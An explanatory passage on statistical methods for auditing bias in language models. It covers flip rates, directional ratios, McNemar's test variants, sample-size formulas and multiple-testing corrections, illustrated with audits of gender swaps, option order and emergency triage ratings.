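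Measuring the shift directly also needs far less data. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess of flips was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.093), but the estimated shift in log-odds was about as large as before, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. This method only works when researchers can see the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It also doesn't show that the shift matters in practice. If a hospital acts only on the final yes or no, a shift that changes 31 answers in 4,472 does little harm, though it could do much more harm on harder cases.

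Moral judgements showed a similar pattern. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) compares four models on personal conflicts that people posted to an online forum. Ratings on a ten-point scale shifted modestly, but in the same direction in every model. The number of flipped verdicts varied much more, from 83 to 280 posts in one comparison. DeepSeek's verdicts were nearly all "not at fault", which left too few flips to compare its results across cultures.

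*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) also provides direct evidence that flips come from close cases. It tested twelve models on judgements about people, presenting the answer options or sentences in two orders. Eight of the models reported their confidence, and in 79 of 82 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was lower on the items that flipped than on those that didn't. But low confidence did not indicate stereotyping. For two related models, Clef and Clef-flash, high-confidence answers followed stereotypes more than low-confidence ones in 20 of 22 categories. Sending only the uncertain decisions to a human reviewer would therefore catch many unstable answers but miss most of the lean towards stereotypes.

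### The same split in multiple-choice tests

The most thorough evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where the edit changes the order of the options instead of a person's gender. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on up to 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. Each model answered every question once per rotation of its options, so each option appeared once under each letter. A question flips if the model's chosen option changes between rotations.

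Researchers often reduce a model's preference for certain letters to a single score, the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to A, B, C and D. It is zero if the model picks every letter equally often. A question that doesn't flip can't raise this score, because the chosen option sits under each letter once and its answers spread evenly. Only flipping questions can make the shares uneven, and this leads to an exact identity:

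pooled score = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the same standard deviation, calculated on the flipping questions alone. Suppose 20% of the questions in a four-option test flip, and 40% of the answers to those questions go to A, with 20% going to each other letter. A then receives 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 40% = 28% of all answers. If 40% of the questions flip and A gets 32.5% of their answers, with the other letters sharing the rest equally, A's overall share is again 28% and the pooled score is identical. In both cases, the pooled score equals the flip rate times the positional skew. With two options, this is the earlier identity between net difference, flip rate and direction index, with both sides halved and the sign removed.

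Ok and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of everyday physical reasoning and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test had nearly the same pooled score, although one had a higher flip rate and the other a stronger skew.

The two factors' correlations with other quantities suggest that they have different sources, which the identity can't establish because it holds whatever the causes. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every flipping question gets at least one wrong answer and an accurate model gives few wrong answers. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit doesn't restrict the flip rate. Within a test, flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, as the margin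 model predicts. When a flipping question was compared with a stable one, the flipping question typically had the smaller gap 85% of the time.

The skew was only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.33). It followed the model's general preference for particular letters, which Ok and colleagues estimated from 5% of the questions and compared with the skew on the rest. Models with stronger letter preferences had a larger skew even at the same accuracy, and on questions whose answers flipped, the answers leaned towards the preferred letters.

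### Changing one factor within the same model

Ok and colleagues then applied two kinds of remedy, prior correction and the reversal product. Prior correction divides the probability of each letter by the model's estimated preference for that letter. They tried two versions of it, PriDe and batch calibration. The reversal product multiplies each option's probability in one ordering by its probability in the reverse ordering, then picks the option with the largest product. The table gives average changes on tests with at least three options, converted from logarithms to percentages.

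| Remedy | Change in flip rate | Change in skew | Model pairs whose ranking depends on option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 15.4% |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 15.4% |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 10.6% |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | −43% | −46% | 10.5% |

Prior correction reduced the skew by at least a third but barely changed the flip rate. In the margin model, it subtracts the same average preference from every question, which reduces μ but doesn't change the variation between questions. Under PriDe, 3.5% of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall flip rate.

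The reversal product mainly reduced the flip rate, but it also lowered the skew by about a quarter. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels a steady preference for early letters over late ones but not a preference for outer letters over inner ones. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences of both kinds to the models' scores on one benchmark. Prior correction therefore separates skew from flip rate more clearly than the reversal product does.

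Another common bias measure is the spread in accuracy across the letters that hold the correct answer. PriDe and the reversal product both cut it from 0.064 to 0.036. This pooled score does not show that one method removed many flips and the other almost none. Fewer flips also do not necessarily mean better answers. The reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with a stable wrong answer by 6.2 points.

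These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison between models, because a remedy changes one thing while the model and the questions stay the same. When two models differ on one measure and not on the other, researchers call the finding a dissociation. But any two models also differ in size, training and the number of questions on which they are nearly undecided, and with enough models some pair will show the pattern by chance. As a control for prior correction, Ok and colleagues also divided by the same preferences with the letters shuffled. Across all tests, the correct preferences lowered the skew by 36%, while the shuffled ones raised it by 34%.

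Prior correction changes the skew more than the flip rate, and the reversal product does the opposite. This rules out the explanation that flip rates are simply harder to change than skews, which prior correction alone would leave open.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. The model gpt-oss-20B picked the stereotypical sentence 82% of the time, and the order of the sentences changed this by only 2 points. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 50%, with a difference of 99.5 points between the two orders, because it answered yes to almost every question. Its neutral average therefore contains no information about stereotypes. Comparing the two models can give the false impression that they cleanly separate directional bias from sensitivity to order. The 82% is also ambiguous, because a model can recognise a stereotype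 without endorsing it.

Their experiment on a single model is more informative. They ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without step-by-step reasoning on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people in which the text often doesn't contain the answer. Swapping two answer options changed 40% to 67% of the answers with reasoning, depending on the category, and 18% to 27% without it. Yet stereotyped answers were more common without reasoning. On a scale from −100 to 100, where positive scores mean that errors follow the stereotype, the score for questions about age rose from 1.5 with reasoning to 7.7 without it. That score also depends on how often the model declines to answer, so the rise may not come entirely from a change in directional bias.

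Option order is still a different matter from gender. A preference for the letter A is a general habit that a few questions are enough to estimate, whereas the effect of gender may vary from one complaint to the next and be harder to remove. One result with a gender swap does fit the pattern. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, told models that assigned urgency levels to emergency patients to disregard demographics. Gemini-3-Flash flipped on 11.7% of pairs with or without the instruction, but the ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 1.34 to 1.10. The instruction did little to either measure for DeepSeek-V3.1, so it is not a dependable remedy. ("Testing flip rates between models" covers how the models in this study differed from one another.)

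### Neutral baselines with uneven responses

A model can also show no lean under one prompt and a clear lean once something is added to it. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families to choose between two groups, for example which group of people to save from death. They posed each choice without a cue, with a cue in favour of group A, and with the same cue in favour of group B. One cue was a statement that the user would be happy if the model favoured that group.

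The response to each cue is measured as a change in log-odds. In one worked example, a model chooses to save the young over the old 60% of the time without a cue. A cue for the young raises this to 80%, a change of 0.98 in log-odds. The matching cue for the old raises the share of old people saved only from 40% to 45%, a change of 0.20. The model is about five times as responsive to the cue for the young as to the cue for the old, and this difference can't be inferred from the 60% baseline.

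Conditions that start near 50% are the most informative, because the choice rate has equal room to move either way. Among conditions with no detectable lean at the start, 44% in the life-saving task (43% after correction for multiple testing) and 39% in BBQ (29% after correction) responded significantly more to one cue than to its mirror image. In DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices, only 9% did (3% after correction). A neutral starting point is harder to define there because the options represent different values rather than interchangeable groups. Noise is unlikely to explain the large responses, since cues moved choice rates by 12 to 18 points on average, while repeating the original prompts moved them by 1 to 2.5.

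In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 chose whether to first treat emergency patients who had arrived by private ambulance from a residential community or those who had walked from a bus terminal. It chose the walkers 47% of the time. Adding the chief of emergency medicine's preference to the prompt raised that share whichever group the chief preferred to treat first. It rose to 81% when the chief preferred the walkers and to 88% when the chief preferred the ambulance patients.

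Across 1,498 conditions, the strength of the original lean explained only 16% of the variation in how uneven the responses were. This unevenness is a different kind of sensitivity from a flip rate, because the edit openly asks for one outcome and a gender swap doesn't. A model may have good reason to respond unevenly, for instance by resisting pressure to discriminate. But the results show that a net difference of zero applies only to the prompt that produced it, and the lean may be different when a real user adds a preference or an example.

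### Correlation across models

"Independent" here means that neither measure determines the other, and that a change to a model can alter one while leaving the other mostly unchanged. The two can still be correlated across real models, and they were positively correlated in the multiple-choice tests. The variances that Ok and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the logarithms of the flip rate and the skew across all combinations of model and benchmark, and nearly 0.5 for four-option benchmarks. Accuracy may be part of the reason, since both tend to be lower when the model does well on a test.

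The margin model suggests that whether language models with more flips have more extreme ratios depends on how the language models differ. If they differ mainly in the spread of their shifts or in noise, those with more flips will have ratios closer to 1. If they differ mainly in the average shift, those with more flips will have more extreme ratios, although their flip rates will be hard to tell apart. If they differ only in how many vignettes lie near the threshold, the flip rate will be unrelated to the ratio but will rise and fall with the net difference.

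A correlation from one set of tests may therefore not hold in another. Blandfort and colleagues compared models' original lean with the direction in which they were easier to push. In BBQ, models with a stronger lean were easier to push away from it (a correlation of −0.37), but in the life-saving task they were easier to push further the way they already leaned (+0.26). When the benchmarks were combined, the correlation was −0.05.

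## Testing direction within one model: McNemar's test on the flips

A model's flips rarely split exactly evenly between two groups, even when the swap has no effect. If run-to-run noise alone causes 60 flips, a split of 33 to 27 would be unremarkable. Researchers therefore need to know how uneven a split has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The usual method comes from the psychologist Quinn McNemar. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging whether two percentages from matched data differ by more than chance, one of which is equivalent to a chi-square test. (Researchers also use it to compare the flip rates of two models, as "Testing flip rates between models" explains.)

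### Flips as coin tosses

Suppose the swap has no effect, so the model refers the woman and the man in a given vignette with the same probability p. A flip against the woman and a flip against the man then both have probability p(1 − p), so any flip is equally likely to go in either direction. This holds even if p is unknown and varies between vignettes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that one run of each version is therefore enough to test a noisy model for directional bias across the vignettes. Finding out which vignettes the swap affects takes repeated runs.

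If the swap has no effect, b follows a binomial distribution with m = b + c trials and probability one half:

probability that b equals k = C(m, k) / 2ᵐ

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of m. The distribution has a mean of m/2 and a standard deviation of √m/2. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − m/2) / (√m/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

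and squaring this gives McNemar's chi-square:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If there is no effect and there are enough flips, χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Model P from the background section had 60 flips, so by chance we would expect about 30 of them to go against women, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The actual number was 40, which gives χ² = 400/60 = 6.7 and a p-value of 0.010. This means that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time.

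If a model always gives the same answer to identical text, a single flip proves that the edit changed a decision, which rules out "no effect" as the null hypothesis. The test instead uses the null hypothesis that flips against women and flips against men are equally common among all the cases the vignettes represent. The calculation is the same, but the chance variation now comes from the choice of vignettes, which should be roughly a random sample of those cases.

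### What the unflipped pairs are for

Pairs in which both patients get the same answer don't favour either direction, so a and d don't appear in the formula. P would have the same χ² if its 60 flips had come from 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000, but the shortfall of women would then be 20 in 100,000 patients, which few hospitals would notice.

Researchers therefore need the total number of pairs to judge the size of the effect, and should report the net difference with a margin of error alongside the p-value. Each pair adds 1, −1 or 0 to b − c, which leads to an approximate 95% interval of

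net difference ± 1.96 × √[(flip rate − net difference²) / n]

| Model | b (against women) | c (against men) | χ² | p-value | Net difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 20 | 6.7 | 0.010 | 2 points (0.5 to 3.5) |
| Q | 70 | 50 | 3.3 | 0.068 | 2 points (−0.1 to 4.1) |
| R | 220 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 2 points (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| S | 245 | 175 | 11.7 | 0.0006 | 7 points (3.0 to 11.0) |

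P, Q and R have the same shortfall of women, but only P's is statistically significant at the 5% level. The reason is clearer when χ² is written in terms of the earlier measures:

χ² = n × net difference² / flip rate = number of flips × direction index²

Doubling the flip rate halves χ² if the net difference stays the same. The extra flips cancel out of b − c on average but add to its chance variation. R's result isn't evidence that R is fair, because its interval includes a lean three times as large as P's.

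The job audits in the background section show the same range of certainty. Denver's split of 12 to 7 against white applicants gives a χ² of 1.3 (p = 0.25), so the lean could easily be due to chance. Chicago's split of 19 to 9 against Black applicants is borderline (p = 0.06), while Washington's 46 to 14 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

### Tests with few flips

The chi-square curve is only a rough approximation of the binomial distribution when there are few flips. Three other versions of the test address this. The continuity correction, which Allen Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring, giving (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). The exact test adds up the binomial probabilities of the observed split and every more uneven split in the same direction, then doubles the total. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from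 the exact p-value.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates the difference between the exact and mid-p versions with 21 children examined before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed overreactive airways and one recovered from them, which makes eight flips. The chance of one or fewer heads in eight coin tosses is (1 + 8)/256 = 0.035, and doubling it gives the two-sided exact p-value, 0.070. Subtracting the chance of exactly one head, 8/256 = 0.031, gives the mid-p value, 0.039. At a 5% threshold, only the mid-p result is significant.

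They then calculated each version's error rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The last column of the table shows the typical number of pairs needed to detect a 25-percentage-point difference 80% of the time.

| Version | p-value, transplant example | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.034 | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
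| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.077 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact | 0.070 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |

The exact test is so conservative because only certain p-values are possible. With 19 flips, as in Denver, the exact p-value is 0.064 for a 14–5 split and 0.019 for a 15–4 split, with nothing in between. A 5% threshold therefore gives a false-positive rate of only 1.9%. The mid-p test counts the 14–5 split as significant, which raises the false-positive rate at 19 flips to 6.4%. The rate is lower at other numbers of flips, and the overall rate stayed below 5% in every scenario.

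Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the plain chi-square if a slightly higher false-positive rate is acceptable, and advise against ever using the other two. They also tried a more complicated exact test that uses the unflipped pairs, and it gave results close to the mid-p test's. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of flips, but the plain chi-square can be too lenient when there are very few. For example, four flips in the same direction give p = 0.046 by chi-square, but 0.0625 by mid-p and 0.125 by the exact test.

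Many audits of language models have this few flips. The exact test needs at least six flips to give a p-value below 0.05, and the mid-p test needs at least five. In Basu and Chakraborty's audit, the model with the highest demographic flip rate had five flips in a hundred pairs, so the exact test would have found no significant lean even if all five had gone against the same group. GPT-5.2 had 15 flips on the Florida criminal records, and its lean would be significant only if at least 12 of them went in the same direction.

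### How many pairs a test needs

Researchers can estimate the required number of pairs before they run a test. Let F be the expected flip rate and D the smallest net difference worth detecting. If there is no lean, the measured net difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(F/n). If the true net difference is D, the standard deviation is √[(F − D²)/n]. To detect the lean 80% of the time at the 5% level, D has to equal 1.96 of the first standard deviation plus 0.84 of the second. Solving for n gives

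n = [1.96√F + 0.84√(F − D²)]² / D²

For a net difference of 2 points, this comes to about 1,175 pairs at a flip rate of 6%, 2,350 at 12% and 8,240 at 42%. Miettinen's more elaborate formula, used in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, gives about 2,340 pairs at 12% and 8,240 at 42%. Detecting S's lean of 7 points would take only about 670 pairs, even though S has a flip rate of 42%. If the true rates were those in the table of invented models, a test with 1,000 pairs would detect P's lean about 73% of the time, Q's 45% and R's 16%.

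When D² is small compared with F, the formula simplifies to about 7.85 × F/D² pairs. The expected number of flips is 7.85 divided by the square of the direction index, which is about 71 flips for a ratio of 2.0, 280 for 1.4 and 3,460 for 1.1. Because the number of flips needed depends on the ratio, a lower flip rate means that more pairs are needed to produce them.

The instability floor matters here because noise adds flips without adding to the lean. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated that getting 25 flips from noise alone with Claude Haiku 4.5 would take 289 vignettes at the model's overall floor, 140 for the least stable decision and 1,125 for the most stable one. They caution that 25 flips is a planning figure and doesn't guarantee that a test can detect anything. With 25 flips, a test has an 80% chance of finding a lean only if the true ratio of flips in one direction to flips in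 the other is more than three to one.

### Effects that cancel between vignettes

McNemar's test, like the net difference, can miss even a large effect that runs in opposite directions on different vignettes. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this using answer probabilities from Haiku's repeated runs. In the first scenario, the swap had no effect. In the second, it raised the probability of a yes by 10 percentage points on every vignette. In the third, it raised the probability by 10 points on half the vignettes and lowered it by 10 on the rest. They ran each scenario 2,000 times at each of four sample sizes, with one answer per version, and applied the exact test. The table shows how often the result was significant.

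| Vignettes | No effect | 10 points up on all | 10 points up on half, down on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 vignettes, the test nearly always detected the uniform shift but almost never the opposing ones, although the flip rates were similar (12.2% and 11.7%). The true net difference under the uniform shift was probably closer to 7 points than to the nominal 10. The shift's average square was 0.007 rather than 0.01, presumably because probabilities already at 100% couldn't rise.

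Comparing the flip rate with the instability floor wouldn't have helped much either, because the opposing shifts raised the expected flip rate by only 0.6 points above the average floor of the two versions. The increase is small because it depends on the square of the effect.

If researchers suspect that the effect differs between medical problems, they can test chest pain and abdominal pain separately, provided they choose the groups before seeing the results. Each group needs as many pairs as a full test. They can also test a single vignette, but detecting a change in the chance of a referral from 50% to 60% takes about 385 runs of each version.

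### Repeated runs and shared templates

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the flips are independent. Suppose a researcher runs 100 vignettes ten times in each version and counts the results as 1,000 pairs. One vignette flips against the woman in all ten runs, and no other vignette flips. The exact test gives p = 0.002. This is good evidence that the swap affects that vignette, but poor evidence of a lean across cases, because all ten flips come from one vignette. A different set of 100 vignettes might include one that always flips against the man.

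Templates cause the same problem. If a researcher inserts fifty names into one chest-pain case, a quirk of that case can affect all fifty pairs. Something similar happened with human testers in the Denver job audits, where one pair accounted for most of the flips against white applicants.

The solution is to reduce each case to one number, such as the average difference between its versions over all runs, and then use a sign-flip test. If the swap has no effect, each case's average difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A computer randomly reverses the signs many times and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. With a single yes-or-no pair per case, this is the same as the exact McNemar test.

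Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used sign-flip tests in an audit from November 2026. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, cases of patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex. The explicit version stated both, and another version used a name instead of stating race. They compared each of seven identities with a white man on the same case. For the 50 cases written by a clinician, they ran each prompt three times and averaged the differences within each case.

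A second set had only six cases, with five runs per prompt. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, however many times the models answer. In an earlier stage of the audit, Young and Matthews tested four models on these six cases and treated the 30 or 60 pairs per comparison as separate. They noted that the resulting p-values apply only to the six cases.

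The earlier stage also shows how sharing a reference group can mislead. When just a name indicated race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 gave patients of all seven other identities slightly higher pain ratings than it gave white men. These seven results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the white men in every comparison had only two names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them. The other patients' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

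### Answers with more than two levels

Emergency departments usually sort patients into several levels of urgency, so a pair can differ in more than two ways. Two extensions of McNemar's test cover this. Both start from a table that counts how often the man's version received level i and the woman's received level j. Bowker's test compares each such count with its mirror image:

χ² = sum over all pairs of levels of (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)² / (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ)

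With k answer levels, Bowker's test has k(k − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. The Stuart–Maxwell test compares only the totals, to see whether women and men receive each level equally often, and has k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two levels, both tests are the same as McNemar's test.

Suppose the model assigns one of three levels: immediate, urgent or routine. In 30 pairs it rates the man immediate and the woman urgent, and in 10 it does the reverse. Pairs that differ between urgent and routine split evenly, with 20 in each direction, as do those that differ between immediate and routine, with 5 in each direction. Bowker's test gives χ² = 10.0 (p = 0.019), and the Stuart–Maxwell test gives χ² = 8.3 (p = 0.016).

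Neither test accounts for the order of the levels, so a significant result may not mean that one group fares worse. To test for directional bias, researchers can count every pair in which the woman gets a less urgent level as b and every pair in which she gets a more urgent one as c. In the example, b is 55 and c is 35, which gives a χ² of 4.4 (p = 0.035). This method treats a drop of two levels the same as a drop of one. A sign-flip test on the average difference in level accounts for the size of each difference, but requires the researcher to decide how much worse each level is than the next.

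Another option is to use a cut-off, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did when they reduced a four-level scale of pain relief to whether the patient received any opioid. McNemar's test then applies directly, but a change from a strong opioid to a weak one no longer counts as a flip.

### Many tests at once

A researcher who runs 100 tests at the 5% level can expect up to five false positives if there is no lean anywhere. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. P's corrected p-value would stay below 0.05 with five tests but not with six. Holm's correction is less severe, because it multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

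Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) ran 720 McNemar tests in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They told four models to answer multiple-choice questions as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a refugee, and compared two personas at a time on the same 100 questions in each of 18 subjects. A flip is a question that the model gets right as one persona and wrong as the other. Only five tests were significant, but about 36 would be significant by chance if the false-positive rate were exactly 5%. Many of the tests probably had too few flips to detect anything. Two results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the correction covered only the comparisons within one group of personas, at most six, so those two could also be due to chance. Combining the subjects would have given each comparison 1,800 questions and a much better chance of detecting a small directional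 bias.

A second experiment had more consistent results. The user stated their sex and gave an answer, and the model judged whether the answer was correct. In every significant comparison, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, including when the answers were wrong. Whether this favours women is unclear, since being told a wrong answer is right is no advantage. Sorokovikova and colleagues describe repeated runs only for a third experiment, on salary advice, where each model answered each prompt 30 times. They analysed the suggested salaries with a different test.

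Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the pain audit. Twenty-five had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a false-discovery-rate correction across the whole study. With Holm's correction applied within each model and outcome, six remained significant, and all six favoured Black patients over white men. In two of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and to Black women than to white men. The p-values were slightly unstable at first because adding a model to the analysis changed the random sign patterns used for the others, which moved one corrected p-value from 0.064 to 0.044. Young and Matthews therefore gave each comparison its own random patterns and increased their number from 10,000 to 200,000.

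The lack of significant results doesn't rule out small leans. For the decision to offer an opioid, Young and Matthews could show that 229 of 238 differences were smaller than 10 percentage points, but only 170 were demonstrably smaller than 5. Their tests could have missed a lean of 2 points, like P's. The evidence on pain ratings is stronger, since all but one of the 238 differences were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point.

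### Pooled flips in a study of AI judges

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test on 18 models that judge which of two responses is better. People had already chosen the better response in each pair. The researchers then made changes designed to mislead the judge, such as adding citations to the worse response or stating that most people preferred it. They tested 12 kinds of bias, with one judgement per version and up to 4,504 pairs per judge, and pooled the flips from all 12. In the table, b counts judgements that went from right to wrong, and c counts those that went from wrong to right.

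| Judge | b | c | Flip rate | Net difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 26.8% | 21.5 points | < 0.001 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 15.0% | 2.1 points | < 0.001 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 17.7% | 1.5 points | 0.056 |

The Skywork model was the only one of the 18 without a significant result. Zhou and colleagues used the continuity correction, but the uncorrected chi-square gives nearly the same p-value, 0.051. The pooled figure also combines kinds of bias with very different effects. Added citations made the model reverse 3.6% of its correct judgements, whereas a statement of the writer's race made it reverse 21.1%. Testing each of the 12 kinds of bias separately, with a correction for multiple tests, would have been more informative.

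The significant results show that accuracy fell by more than chance would explain, and Zhou and colleagues interpret this as systematic bias rather than random noise. But the judges were right more than half the time to begin with, so an edit that merely confused them would also turn more right judgements wrong than wrong ones right. Repeating the test with edits of similar length that favour neither response would show how much of the drop comes from confusion.

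## Testing flip rates between models: the emergency-triage study

McNemar's test can also check whether one model flips more often than another on the same vignettes, regardless of which patients the flips disadvantage. Young and Matthews used it this way in EQUITRIAGE, a May 2026 audit in which five models rated how urgently emergency patients needed care. One model flipped more than three times as often as any other, and a different one had by far the strongest bias against women. The researchers concluded that sensitivity and direction can vary separately, but they didn't have enough evidence on run-to-run noise to support that conclusion.

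### Gender swaps in emergency records

Many emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews took their cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of anonymised records of emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They turned 9,368 records, spread across the five levels and eight kinds of complaint, into vignettes listing the patient's name, age, gender, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The database contains no names, so they added first names common among people of the patient's gender and race.

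The swap changes gender and name together. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, becomes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same vital signs. The study excluded 22 vignettes about pregnancy, prostate trouble and other complaints tied to one sex, because a swap would make no sense for them. This left 9,346 pairs.

Each model rated both versions at temperature 0 under four prompts:

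- The baseline prompt asks the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and give a level with a brief justification.
- The step-by-step prompt asks for reasoning about the complaint, the vital signs and the likely resources before the level.
- The fairness prompt adds an instruction to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The blind prompt uses the baseline wording but removes the patient's name, age and gender from the vignette and turns the remaining pronouns into "they".

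This came to about 374,000 ratings. None of the five models was among the strongest by late 2026, so the results don't show what the best current models would do. Other researchers have tested more model families. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models and also reported unequal urgency ratings for the same symptoms.

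### Baseline results

A flip in this study is any change of level between the two versions, and it counts against the patient who got the less urgent level. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Exact agreement with the hospital's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (9.3–10.5) | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 37% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (11.1–12.4) | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 44% |
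| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (11.4–12.7) | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 36% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (12.1–13.4) | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 35% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (42.8–44.8) | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 35% |

DeepSeek and Gemini leaned against women. Nemotron leaned slightly against men, and the intervals for the other two models included 1. DeepSeek's lean was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against women and 10 against men, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8. Its ratio also rose with the patient's age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. Young and Matthews point out that this is the reverse of a well-known pattern in heart-attack care, where the gap in deaths between women and men is widest among younger patients.

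A less urgent rating is usually worse for the patient, but it can be more accurate, because all five models put too many patients at level 2. For example, if the hospital rated a patient level 4 and a model rates the same patient level 2 as a man and level 3 as a woman, the woman's rating is closer to the hospital's. The ratio therefore shows who would wait longer, but it is only weak evidence of whose rating was more accurate.

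Group averages would hardly have revealed DeepSeek's directional bias. The share of women it placed at levels 1 or 2 differed from the share of men by 2.4 percentage points, within the 5-point limit the researchers had set in advance. Its levels also predicted hospital admission about equally well for both genders. For example, 43% of the women and 43% of the men it placed at level 3 had been admitted. That comparison is between different patients who received the same level, so the admission rates can match even if the model gives the same patient a less urgent level when described as a woman than when described as a man.

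### McNemar's test between two models

To compare Gemini with Nemotron, we sort the 9,346 vignettes into those that both models flipped, those that only Gemini flipped, those that only Nemotron flipped and those that neither flipped. The first and last groups contribute equally to the two models' flip rates, so any difference between the rates comes from vignettes that only one model flipped. If the models were equally prone to flipping, each of those vignettes would be as likely to have been flipped by Gemini as by Nemotron. The test is therefore the coin-toss calculation from the previous section, with models in place of genders.

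Young and Matthews published a chi-square of 2,188.4 for this pair but not the four counts. The counts can be worked out from the other figures. Gemini flipped 1,098 vignettes, and Nemotron's rate of 43.8% means about 4,094. Let G be the number flipped only by Gemini and N the number flipped only by Nemotron. The vignettes flipped by both are in both totals, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

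N − G = 4,094 − 1,098 = 2,996

The published figure includes the continuity correction, so

(2,996 − 1)² / (N + G) = 2,188.4

which gives N + G ≈ 4,099. N is therefore about 3,548 and G about 551. Subtracting G from Gemini's total leaves about 547 flipped by both. Rounding in the published rates could shift these counts by ten or so.

| | Nemotron flipped | Nemotron did not flip |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini flipped** | about 550 | about 550 |
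| **Gemini did not flip** | about 3,550 | about 4,700 |

If the flip rates were equal, we would expect each "only" group to hold about 2,050 vignettes, with a standard deviation of 32. Nemotron's group is about 47 standard deviations above the expected count, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The table also shows that the "both" group is only slightly larger than the 480 or so vignettes expected if the two models flipped independently. Nemotron flipped half of the vignettes that Gemini flipped and 43% of the rest, so knowing which patients are borderline for one model doesn't help much in predicting which are borderline for the other.

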